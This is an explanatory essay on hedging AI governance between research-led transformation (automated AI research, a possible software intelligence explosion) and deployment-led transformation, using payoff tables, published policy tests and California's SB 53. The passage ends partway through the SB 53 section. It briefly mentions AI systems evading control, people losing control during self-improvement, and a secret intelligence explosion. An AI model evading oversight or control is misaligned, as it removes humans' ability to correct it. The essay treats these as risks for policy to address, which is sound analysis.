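# Hedging AI governance between research-led and deployment-led transformation

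## What are research-led and deployment-led transformation?

AI governance is the set of laws, public bodies and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Designing it requires some forecast of how AI will change the world, but forecasters disagree about both how and when the change will happen. Some expect research-led transformation, in which the decisive change happens inside a few laboratories as AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Others expect deployment-led transformation, in which it happens in offices, hospitals, factories and ministries as AI takes over ordinary work. Governments must settle rules, budgets and institutions before they know which forecast is right, and a rule that suits one kind of transformation may do little in the other. Hedging means giving up something in the likelier case to avoid losing badly in the other.

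In a *research-led transformation*, the decisive gains come from AI systems automating AI research inside frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), before those gains reach wide use. The activity to watch is internal use, which means a developer running its own model, for research or other purposes, before or without releasing it. In a *deployment-led transformation*, the decisive effects come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy. Those effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, firms and daily use, which may be fast or slow. In either case, offices use chatbots and AI developers use AI to write code, so the definitions differ only over where the decisive step happens.

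### How AI research could speed itself up

AI researchers work mostly at computers, on code, data and experiments that other software could in principle handle. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson build the research-led argument on this premise in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If an AI system could manage the whole research cycle, from choosing a question and designing an experiment to training the next model, its developer could copy it. Eth and Davidson expect that the copies would soon outnumber the leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. The copies would try to improve the software, including network architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Each improvement would let the same chips run more or cleverer copies, which would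 then look for the next improvement.

If each turn of this loop is faster than the last, the result is a *software-only intelligence explosion*, meaning self-accelerating AI progress from better algorithms alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Because this doesn't require building a chip factory first, Eth and Davidson think the first fully automated research systems could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

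The loop may also fade, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how the first automated researchers could double the performance of the next generation, but that generation could improve its successor by only a factor of 1.5, so progress would speed up briefly and then slow. They write that rapid, sustained progress requires that doubling inputs at least doubles outputs, many times over.

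A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this condition. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and assume that the automated workforce grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and *r* is 2, the next two take about eight and a half months and six months. If *r* is one half, they take two years and then four. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant. So a fairly modest difference in returns separates an explosion from a fizzle. (No explosion runs for ever, of course. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also model how far software stands from its effective limits, and how much researchers lose by working in parallel.)

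To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare the speed of past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers, their proxy for research effort. Software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar estimates and conclude that there is a "roughly even chance" that the loop would accelerate progress.

All this assumes that AI does the whole job. With people still in the loop, better software raises total research effort by less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for that. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when

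r × s × c > 1,

where *s* is the percentage rise in effective research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability, and *c* is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Of the three, *s* is the hardest to measure. Their rough calibration leaves the product below 1 for now, though rising. In a companion note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, two of the economists add that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

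One possible reason for a low *s* is that AI does only some of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps in an orchard by picking the low-hanging fruit. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives a formula for this limit, which depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how well it performs them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. In the strictest case, where every task is needed in a fixed proportion, the formula implies that a given research budget buys only twice the progress even if AI does half the tasks perfectly and at no cost. If AI does nine tenths of the tasks this way, the budget buys ten times as much.

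The share need not stay fixed, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models tasks as hard to substitute for one another, but in its model better technology both gets more out of each unit of compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI) and shrinks the fraction of tasks that only people can do. A limit that looks fixed today may therefore rise as the loop continues. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the subject of the strongest objection.

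The best-known advocates of the research-led picture work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop in the next 2 to 10 years and to come out of it far beyond human ability. Anthropic, a frontier developer, treats self-improvement as a real possibility in *When AI builds itself* and warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open their slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, with a passage containing the boldest version of the claim. According to that passage, medicine, law and robotics may lag, but once models automate AI research "that's enough", because the automated engineers will clear the remaining bottlenecks themselves.

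### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They grant that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would be very valuable, probably worth a few percentage points of growth a year, but they deny that R&D would be AI's best use.

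Erdil and Barnett start by arguing that R&D explains little of past growth. US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that neither more labour nor more capital accounts for, contributed about 0.8 percentage points of that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to privately financed R&D. Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 points to public R&D, which has a much smaller budget but larger spillovers. R&D therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20% of labour productivity growth. Capital deepening (more and better equipment per worker) accounts for around half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how account for much of the rest.

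They then ask how much an economy gains from more of each input. In the United States, 1% more labour yields about 0.6% more output, an elasticity of 0.6. They put the elasticity for R&D at roughly a fifth of that. Even if R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity, as some economists assume, its elasticity is about 0.3, half that of labour. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company with a machine that can do any job should therefore use it mostly for ordinary jobs.

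Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many other jobs before it can replace researchers, because an AI that can do everything a researcher does can do most other jobs too. They went through fourteen tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others require manual work, instruments, coordination with colleagues or long stretches of independent work.

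This argument is weaker for AI research than for medicine. Critics of the essay answered that AI researchers handle no toxic samples, earn very high salaries and work in a lightly regulated field that AI developers know better than any other. In research, an occasional brilliant idea can also make up for many failures, which suits a system that is clever but unreliable. These are decent reasons to expect AI research to be automated early, whatever happens in medical science.

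### Would compute stop the loop?

Erdil and Barnett have a separate argument against the software-only explosion. They accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. That is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, so the two sides hardly differ over how quickly ideas get harder to find. They disagree mainly about whether more thinking can produce progress without more experiments, which require compute.

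Economists express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but below 1 the scarce input limits output, however much of the other is added. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is 0.7. They say that at this value a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

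In the standard formula, with an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on research labour and compute, research output rises at most about fivefold if compute stays fixed, however much the supply of labour grows. This ceiling is sensitive to the weights. It is about thirteenfold if compute has a weight of one third, and about two and a half times if compute has a weight of two thirds.

Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle, along with the months that each training run takes. They think both would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments a chip can run, the limit on experiments rises as software improves. Davidson later addressed the 0.7 argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent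 a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. In the discussion that followed, one participant objected that both sides were making assumptions about which input is scarce today. For example, a laboratory with enormous compute and one slow researcher would gain far more than fivefold from extra researchers.

The counterargument is that the compute needed for some experiments may not fall. If an idea can be shown to work only at the scale of the largest current models, each generation needs bigger tests than the last. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu were the first to try to estimate the elasticity for frontier AI research. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and the loop could run. Once they account for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, the estimate drops to about zero, a tighter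 bottleneck than Erdil and Barnett assumed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill argue that direct tests, such as randomised compute budgets for research teams, would do more to settle the question than further modelling.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that decades of better programming tools have not caused explosive scientific progress. That is fair, but they were writing when GPT-4.5 was current, before the coding agents of 2026. The 0.7 figure is a reasonable placeholder but a poor basis for confidence. Erdil and Barnett themselves acknowledge that the evidence is low quality and that a software-only explosion is unlikely but not ruled out.

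### Economic value and sudden jumps

The dispute contains two questions that people often treat as one: where most of the economic value of AI will arise, and where a sudden jump in capability would arise, if there is one. The 20% share and the elasticity of 0.6 are relevant to the first question, but only the compute argument is relevant to the second.

One could accept every figure in Erdil and Barnett's growth accounts and still expect a research-led transformation. A developer could rent 95% of its chips to customers and keep 5% for automated research. Nearly all its revenue would come from deployment, as Erdil and Barnett predict, but the feedback loop could still run on the 5% if the returns were high enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their argument requires only that "some significant fraction" of AI resources go to research, not most of them.

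The inference also fails in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop requires only narrow capabilities. Algorithms might improve at an accelerating rate with little effect on the economy, for instance because AI learns fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check and lacks the data for messier work. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could solve old problems in mathematics while progress elsewhere remains slow, though a narrow system might also happen to find a method that applies to everything.

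The distinction matters to governments because economic value drives employment, tax revenue and public opinion, whereas a jump in capability affects security and who holds power, perhaps before it affects GDP at all. Some of Erdil and Barnett's critics argued that automated research in chip design, cyber operations or weapons could shift the balance of power between states by more than its share of economic output suggests.

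### Fast and slow deployment

Erdil and Barnett argue against an intelligence explosion, but they still expect AI to automate labour so widely that economic growth accelerates, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. Growth would accelerate because a larger economy reinvests in capital, including chips, and learns by doing. They reject the idea that this begins with geniuses in a data centre. Instead, they foresee waves of automation that displace workers on a large scale over several years or even decades, followed by explosive growth.

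The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the slow version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, and they see a speed limit at each stage. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the whole layout around it, some forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor had also surveyed about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk, and most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. In a separate example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate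 in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually growing role in AI research, with no single moment of take-off. But they say their main argument holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about whether a capability that stays inside a laboratory can matter much, which is a deeper disagreement than the one over diminishing returns.

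The AI Futures Project replies that the pace depends on the most eager users, and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors simply started using ChatGPT; the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. More importantly, the adopters who matter in the group's scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. A laboratory needs no procurement committee's approval and already uses its newest models. The group agrees that its curves for progress have no discontinuity, though they are very steep.

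This seems right about laboratories, because the reasons hospitals adopt technology slowly hardly apply to a software company using its own software. It is less convincing about the next step, when a new capability has to be used in clinics, courts and power grids. On the deployment-led side, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military use from their analysis. This is a gap, because military use is one of the more likely ways for a capability to have large effects without diffusing through the economy.

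### Both, or neither

Research-led and deployment-led transformation are compatible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect automated research to speed up technology in general, then robotics, and then industry, in what they call an industrial explosion. That transformation would be research-led at the start and visible everywhere by the end. Deployment could also come first. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic loop in which revenue from deployment buys chips and data, which improve the next models. They expect such loops to be slower than the software loop. But a research effort that stalls for lack of compute could restart once deployment has paid for more.

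There may also be no transformation of either kind. The bottlenecks Jones describes could limit research to modest gains, while organisations adopt AI so slowly, or for such minor tasks, that the result wouldn't count as a transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is slightly different, because they do expect a transformation, but over decades. A policy designed for uncertainty should also be tolerable if it imposes real burdens and the danger it guards against never arises.

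For governance, the pictures differ most in who would know that a transformation was under way. Erdil and Barnett call their version of the future "diffuse and salient", with people losing jobs and complaining, and public opinion shifting well before the largest effects. In the research-led case, the early signs would be in company records. A central quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' model is how much computing developers use to run AI for their own research, and they could find no public data on what share of research spending this makes up. Developers publish some figures voluntarily, but outsiders see only what companies choose to release or the law requires them to disclose. The table shows what each picture implies if it is broadly correct, with separate rows for the two speeds of deployment.

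| Picture | Where change happens | Who sees it first | Warning for outsiders | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-led | Inside a few frontier developers, through internal use | The developers' researchers and executives, then anyone they inform | Possibly months, and little of it in products or job statistics | The developers; governments with access to their information or leverage over their compute |
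| Deployment-led, fast | Across most kinds of work, in successive waves | Workers, employers and customers, then statistical agencies | Probably years of visible disruption before explosive growth | Legislatures, labour and tax authorities, sector regulators, employers |
| Deployment-led, slow | Sector by sector, as organisations change how they work | Adopting organisations, their users and their regulators | Decades overall, though single accidents may come without notice | Sector regulators, courts, professional bodies, the organisations themselves |

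## How can policies be compared when the odds are disputed?

Suppose a government has the money and legislative time for one large AI programme. It could oversee what frontier developers do inside their laboratories, write rules for the sectors that use AI, or build shared information capacity, meaning staff, data and testing skills that would be useful whether the transformation is research-led or deployment-led. The best choice depends on which kind of transformation it is, and nobody can settle that yet. Decision theory offers several ways to choose anyway.

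The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Doing nothing scores zero, and higher is better. Regret is the difference between a choice's payoff and the best payoff available in the case that occurs.

| Programme | Payoff if research-led | Payoff if deployment-led | Regret if research-led | Regret if deployment-led | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory oversight | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
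| Sectoral rules | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shared information capacity | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

### Dominance and expected value

One programme *dominates* another if it is at least as good in both cases and better in at least one. Checking for dominance requires no probabilities, but none of the three programmes dominates another. The check does rule out splitting the budget equally between laboratory oversight and sectoral rules, if half a programme brings half the benefit. That split would yield 5.5 in the research-led case and 5 in the deployment-led case, and shared capacity yields more in both.

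*Expected value* weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the probability of the research-led case, the expected values are:

- laboratory oversight: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- sectoral rules: p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p
- shared capacity: 6

Shared capacity is therefore the best option when *p* lies between 2/7 (about 29%) and 1/2. Below that range sectoral rules are best, and above it laboratory oversight is. Two officials who put the probability at 30% and 48% disagree about the future but would both choose shared capacity. Officials at 48% and 52% would choose differently, but the choice hardly matters, since at 52% laboratory oversight is worth 6.16 and shared capacity 6.

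### Regret and mixed programmes

A government that distrusts all such probabilities can use *minimax regret*, choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. By this rule, shared capacity is again the best option, with a largest regret of 4.

The government can lower its largest regret from 4 to 3 by putting a quarter of the budget into laboratory oversight and three quarters into shared capacity. The payoffs are then 7 and 5, and the regret is 3 in either case. No other mix of the three policies has a largest regret below 3. At *p* = 0.4 the mix has an expected value of 5.8, so the government gives up 0.2 on average. This hedge loses a point in the likelier case and gains one in the other.

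Minimax regret has two drawbacks. It gives a case with a probability of 1% the same weight as one with a probability of 50%, and its results depend on which other options are listed. Suppose we add a strict licensing regime with payoffs of 16 and −1. The best result in the research-led case is now 16, so the largest regret of shared capacity rises to 10, while that of laboratory oversight stays at 6. Adding the regime therefore switches the rule's choice among single programmes to laboratory oversight, even though the regime is not chosen. Expected value at *p* = 0.4 still favours shared capacity.

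The calculation for the mix also assumes that benefits are proportional to funding, so a quarter of a programme brings a quarter of its benefit. This may not be true of real agencies. If a quarter-sized inspectorate is too small to carry out any inspections, the mix yields only 4.5 in either case, and its largest regret is 5.5, which is worse than for shared capacity alone. But if the first quarter of the money brings half the benefit of oversight, because inspectors start with the most important questions, the mix yields 9.5 and 5.5 in the two cases, and its largest regret falls to 2.5.

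Harm may not scale proportionally either. Perhaps the payoff of 1 for sectoral rules represents a catastrophe that no amount of success elsewhere could offset. If that payoff should be −50, shared capacity beats sectoral rules whenever *p* exceeds 1/29, or about 3.4%.

### The value of finding out

Expected value can also measure how much information is worth. At *p* = 0.4, a government that learned the answer before choosing would get 10 four times in ten and 8 six times in ten, an average of 8.8. The best average it can get without knowing is 6. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 2.8, nearly half as much as the best programme.

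Real indicators are less reliable. One that points to the right case 80% of the time, whichever case is true, is worth 1.36, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because shared capacity remains at least as good as the alternatives whatever the indicator shows. So a government should pay for evidence only if that evidence could change its choice.

*Option value* is the value of keeping a later choice open. Suppose the government starts with shared capacity and learns which transformation is under way halfway through the period that matters. If it can then switch to the better programme, it averages 7.4, so the option to switch is worth 1.4. But a research-led transformation may give outsiders only months of warning. If the government always learns of that case too late to act, the option is worth only 0.6. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026),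 which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, advises officials to ask of any proposal whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can speed up its collection.

### Three published tests

Governments have no payoff table, of course. People who write about AI policy have instead proposed tests that a measure should pass.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose robustness as the test in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the key assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In the example, all three programmes pass because none has a negative payoff, while the licensing regime fails with a payoff of −1. The test can rule measures out, but it can't rank those that pass.

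Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it) into four groups. They describe three as "no regret": protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical and institutional expertise, and direct safeguards such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes promoting competition, partly through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They concede that measures in this fourth group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and staying ready to change course.

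Strictly speaking, the fourth group fails their own test. Being ready to change course doesn't fully solve this, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies.

The second test comes from Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They call their 23 recommendations "low-regret" and hold each to five criteria. A measure should:

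1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

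The third criterion is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's test, applied to one assumption. The others screen for side effects that are easy to miss in a payoff table. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues say they are so careful because they aren't certain that the benefits of deliberately pacing AI research would outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

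A "low-regret" policy here is one that loses little if the danger never arrives, but in decision theory, regret also includes the gains a government misses by choosing something too weak. In the example, sectoral rules do no harm in either case, yet they carry the largest regret of the three programmes. A package of modest preparations could satisfy all five criteria and still fall far short in a fast research-led transformation. Fist and colleagues propose planning stronger action in advance, as a trigger rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. They add that concrete thresholds might help rival camps compromise, because some disagreements over pacing come from different predictions about whether anyone will ever reach the threshold.

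The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same measure. The Institute for Progress report recommends tighter US controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor class hardware export controls as nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They reject nonproliferation because they think it concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. A better estimate of *p* wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the payoff in the deployment-led column, including whether that payoff is positive.

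The third test is the "radical optionality" of Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the information channels, expertise and flexible legal powers that they would need later. The case depends on four assumptions:

- there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years;
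- its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain;
- a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight;
- building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

In the example, this supports shared capacity plus the option to switch. The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption, because an option is of little use to a government that has nobody able to exercise it. The test also counts against some deregulation. In 2025, Congress considered barring US states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock oppose such a bar partly because it would have removed the states' options without putting any federal rules in their place.

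### Is almost unlimited spending justified?

Winter and Bullock also say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on their options. Their expected-value argument is that even with a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

Part of this argument holds up. A programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth 20 times its cost, and returns a thousand times its cost if success is worth 20,000 times as much. The Institute for Progress report asks for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. Twenty thousand times that is $1.68 trillion, which isn't outlandish if a transition on the scale of the Industrial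 Revolution is at stake and CAISI could improve it.

But the size of a budget should depend on what each additional million buys, and this calculation treats the whole programme as one purchase. Winter and Bullock call higher funding necessary but not sufficient. They note that private employers can pay orders of magnitude more than governments and that US hiring procedures are outdated, so extra money may soon buy little. The $84 million figure corresponds to a staff of 184. At the same ratio, a budget of $10 billion would require about 22,000 people. Fist and colleagues report that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use AI chips. More funding can train more specialists, but training takes time.

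The argument also holds only if the 95% is harmless waste. A 5% chance of a large gain and a 5% chance of an equally large loss cancel out, leaving only the cost of the programme. Winter and Bullock allow for this by telling governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and they accept that a stronger agency might abuse its powers. But if governments could reliably identify such measures in advance, much of the uncertainty that motivates the essay would be gone.

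Political capital is the least convincing item on their list. By their own count, only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023, so a fight over AI capacity would displace something else, quite possibly another AI bill. People who work on pandemics or nuclear war could also make the same 95-to-5 argument for unlimited budgets for their own work.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. A government that takes transformative AI seriously should keep adding capacity until the next hire or dataset looks unlikely to help. The United States is probably well short of that point, since the UK's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, its US counterpart.

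### What the rival camps agreed on

Another way to find measures that suit both cases is to ask people with opposing views what they would both support. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, did this with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The idea came from a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

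The essay lists eleven points of agreement, and the last six concern policy:

- Alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only line of defence.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers.
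- Governments should build the expertise to track both AI capabilities and their diffusion.
- The diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The last point is the most striking because the two sides disagree about whether such an explosion is likely, yet both want information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to leave the companies quickly. In effect, they agree that shared information capacity has a positive payoff in both columns.

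The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree sharply about the future of AI, mainly over "strong AGI", by which they mean systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. In the *AI 2027* group, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it solely in a laboratory, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also consider alignment one helpful safeguard among several, while the *AI 2027* group considers it essential for strong AGI because it expects the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

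Legal scholars call this kind of agreement *incompletely theorized*, because people settle what to do without settling why. It suits urgent problems and disputes that are unlikely to be resolved soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. The Federation of American Scientists observes that several camps could support the same AI policies for different reasons.

These agreements have weaknesses. Because the parties never work out their reasons, they may not know when the agreement will stop holding. One side, for instance, might stop supporting diffusion as soon as a new model seemed able to automate research. The wording can also be too general to guide decisions. None of the eleven points in the Asterisk essay deals with export controls, licensing or open-weight models, where the two worldviews lead to different policies. And agreement between two camps is decent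 evidence that a measure suits the futures they each expect, but only weak evidence that it works. Both could be wrong about audits, for example. The signatories also didn't include people who regard AI as mostly hype, a third camp that the Federation of American Scientists describes.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using probabilities for these decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, they argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise theory, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government can justify restricting people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

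They wrote about human extinction, but the odds of a research-led transformation have a similar problem, as the conflicting estimates of the compute bottleneck show.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can list all the possible events for frontier AI, so it is unclear what the probabilities should be assigned to. The illustrative table is also incomplete, with no column for possibilities such as purely military use or no transformation at all.

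One reply is that the critics expect too much of a probability. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, these figures measure how strongly a person believes something, and the theory requires only that the person's beliefs be consistent with one another. That is true, but consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

The practical arguments for using numbers are better. Numbers are easier to compare than words like "plausible", according to the forum post *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. Readers can also see them change as evidence arrives, and later check who forecast well. A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used numbers in roughly this way. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) what they would expect if AI systems achieved certain test results.

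Governments are still betting when they choose a policy without stating a probability. If the payoffs in the example are right, an official who chooses sectoral rules to get the best average result is acting as if *p* were below 2/7.

The official also does not need an exact figure. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends two numbers in place of one. *Belief* counts only the evidence in favour of a claim, and *plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the brief, illustrates this with a six-sided die. A person has seen one face with a star and two without, and the other three are hidden. The belief that the die will land on a star is therefore 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6.

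If the evidence about research-led transformation were equally thin, *p* could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and each of the three programmes would be best for some values in that range. But laboratory oversight and sectoral rules could each have an expected value as low as about 3.3, while shared capacity would stay at 6. A cautious government could therefore choose shared capacity without settling on a single probability.

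A harder objection is that the payoffs are uncertain too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the consequences of AI policies are as uncertain as the risks, including whether a policy will help or harm. If laboratory oversight entrenched a few large companies, its payoff in the deployment-led case might be −4 instead of 2. Oversight would then beat shared capacity only when *p* exceeded 5/7, up from 1/2. Ranges of probability don't address uncertainty about payoffs, but a government can test whether its choice would change under different payoffs, as it can with different odds.

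The same essay distinguishes uncertainty that more evidence can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observation is unlikely to settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on events that haven't happened. The dispute over compute seems at least partly like the asteroid case, since experiments could help to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce.

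### Can there be a coherent middle course?

Even with better evidence, the two worldviews might be too different to combine. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that each rests on its own account of how technology affects society, and that mixing them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". If they are wrong, they expect their whole worldview to be wrong. They had warned in the earlier essay that a compromise on the policy dilemma is "unlikely to work". Nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks of ordinary AI by concentrating the market, while spreading open models would do the reverse.

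This warning is fair when applied to beliefs, since it makes little sense to expect half an explosion in AI research. But a person who is unsure which of two coherent accounts is true can choose a policy that does reasonably well under either. In the example, the equal split between laboratory oversight and sectoral rules is a poor compromise, but the mix of oversight and shared capacity is a good one, and neither requires anyone to believe in a half-research-led future. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this point in AI as Normal Technology, where they write that common ground in policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, and that even the easy measures will be a huge challenge in practice.

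The two worldviews also do not cover every possibility. The Federation of American Scientists allows that some capabilities could improve steeply while adoption elsewhere is slow, which would call for both laboratory oversight and sectoral rules.

The objection is strongest where one measure rules out another. A government can pay for model testing and hospital inspections from the same budget, but it can't both permit and prevent the release of a particular open-weight model. It could delay the release while it gathers evidence, or limit only models with certain dangerous capabilities. With either choice, the government still takes a side to some degree, but a delay is easier to reverse.

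## What do transparency duties and incident reports reveal in each case?

Both camps in the Asterisk essay want information to leave AI companies quickly, and legislatures have four main ways to achieve this. A transparency duty makes a company publish information, and a reporting duty makes it inform a public authority, often in confidence. Incident reporting is a reporting duty whose deadline starts when something goes wrong. Whistleblower protection lets employees speak up without losing their jobs.

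These channels reach different readers, so they can change different decisions. California put all four into one law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

### What SB 53 brings to light

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

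A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits these risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Hospitals choosing software and medical regulators deciding which tools to inspect can use this report, so publication has some value in a deployment-led transformation. It has less value in a research-led one, because the report is due only when the developer makes a model available to third parties, not when it uses a model only for internal research. The framework must cover internal use, but it describes the company's procedures, which could stay the same while AI took over most of the research.

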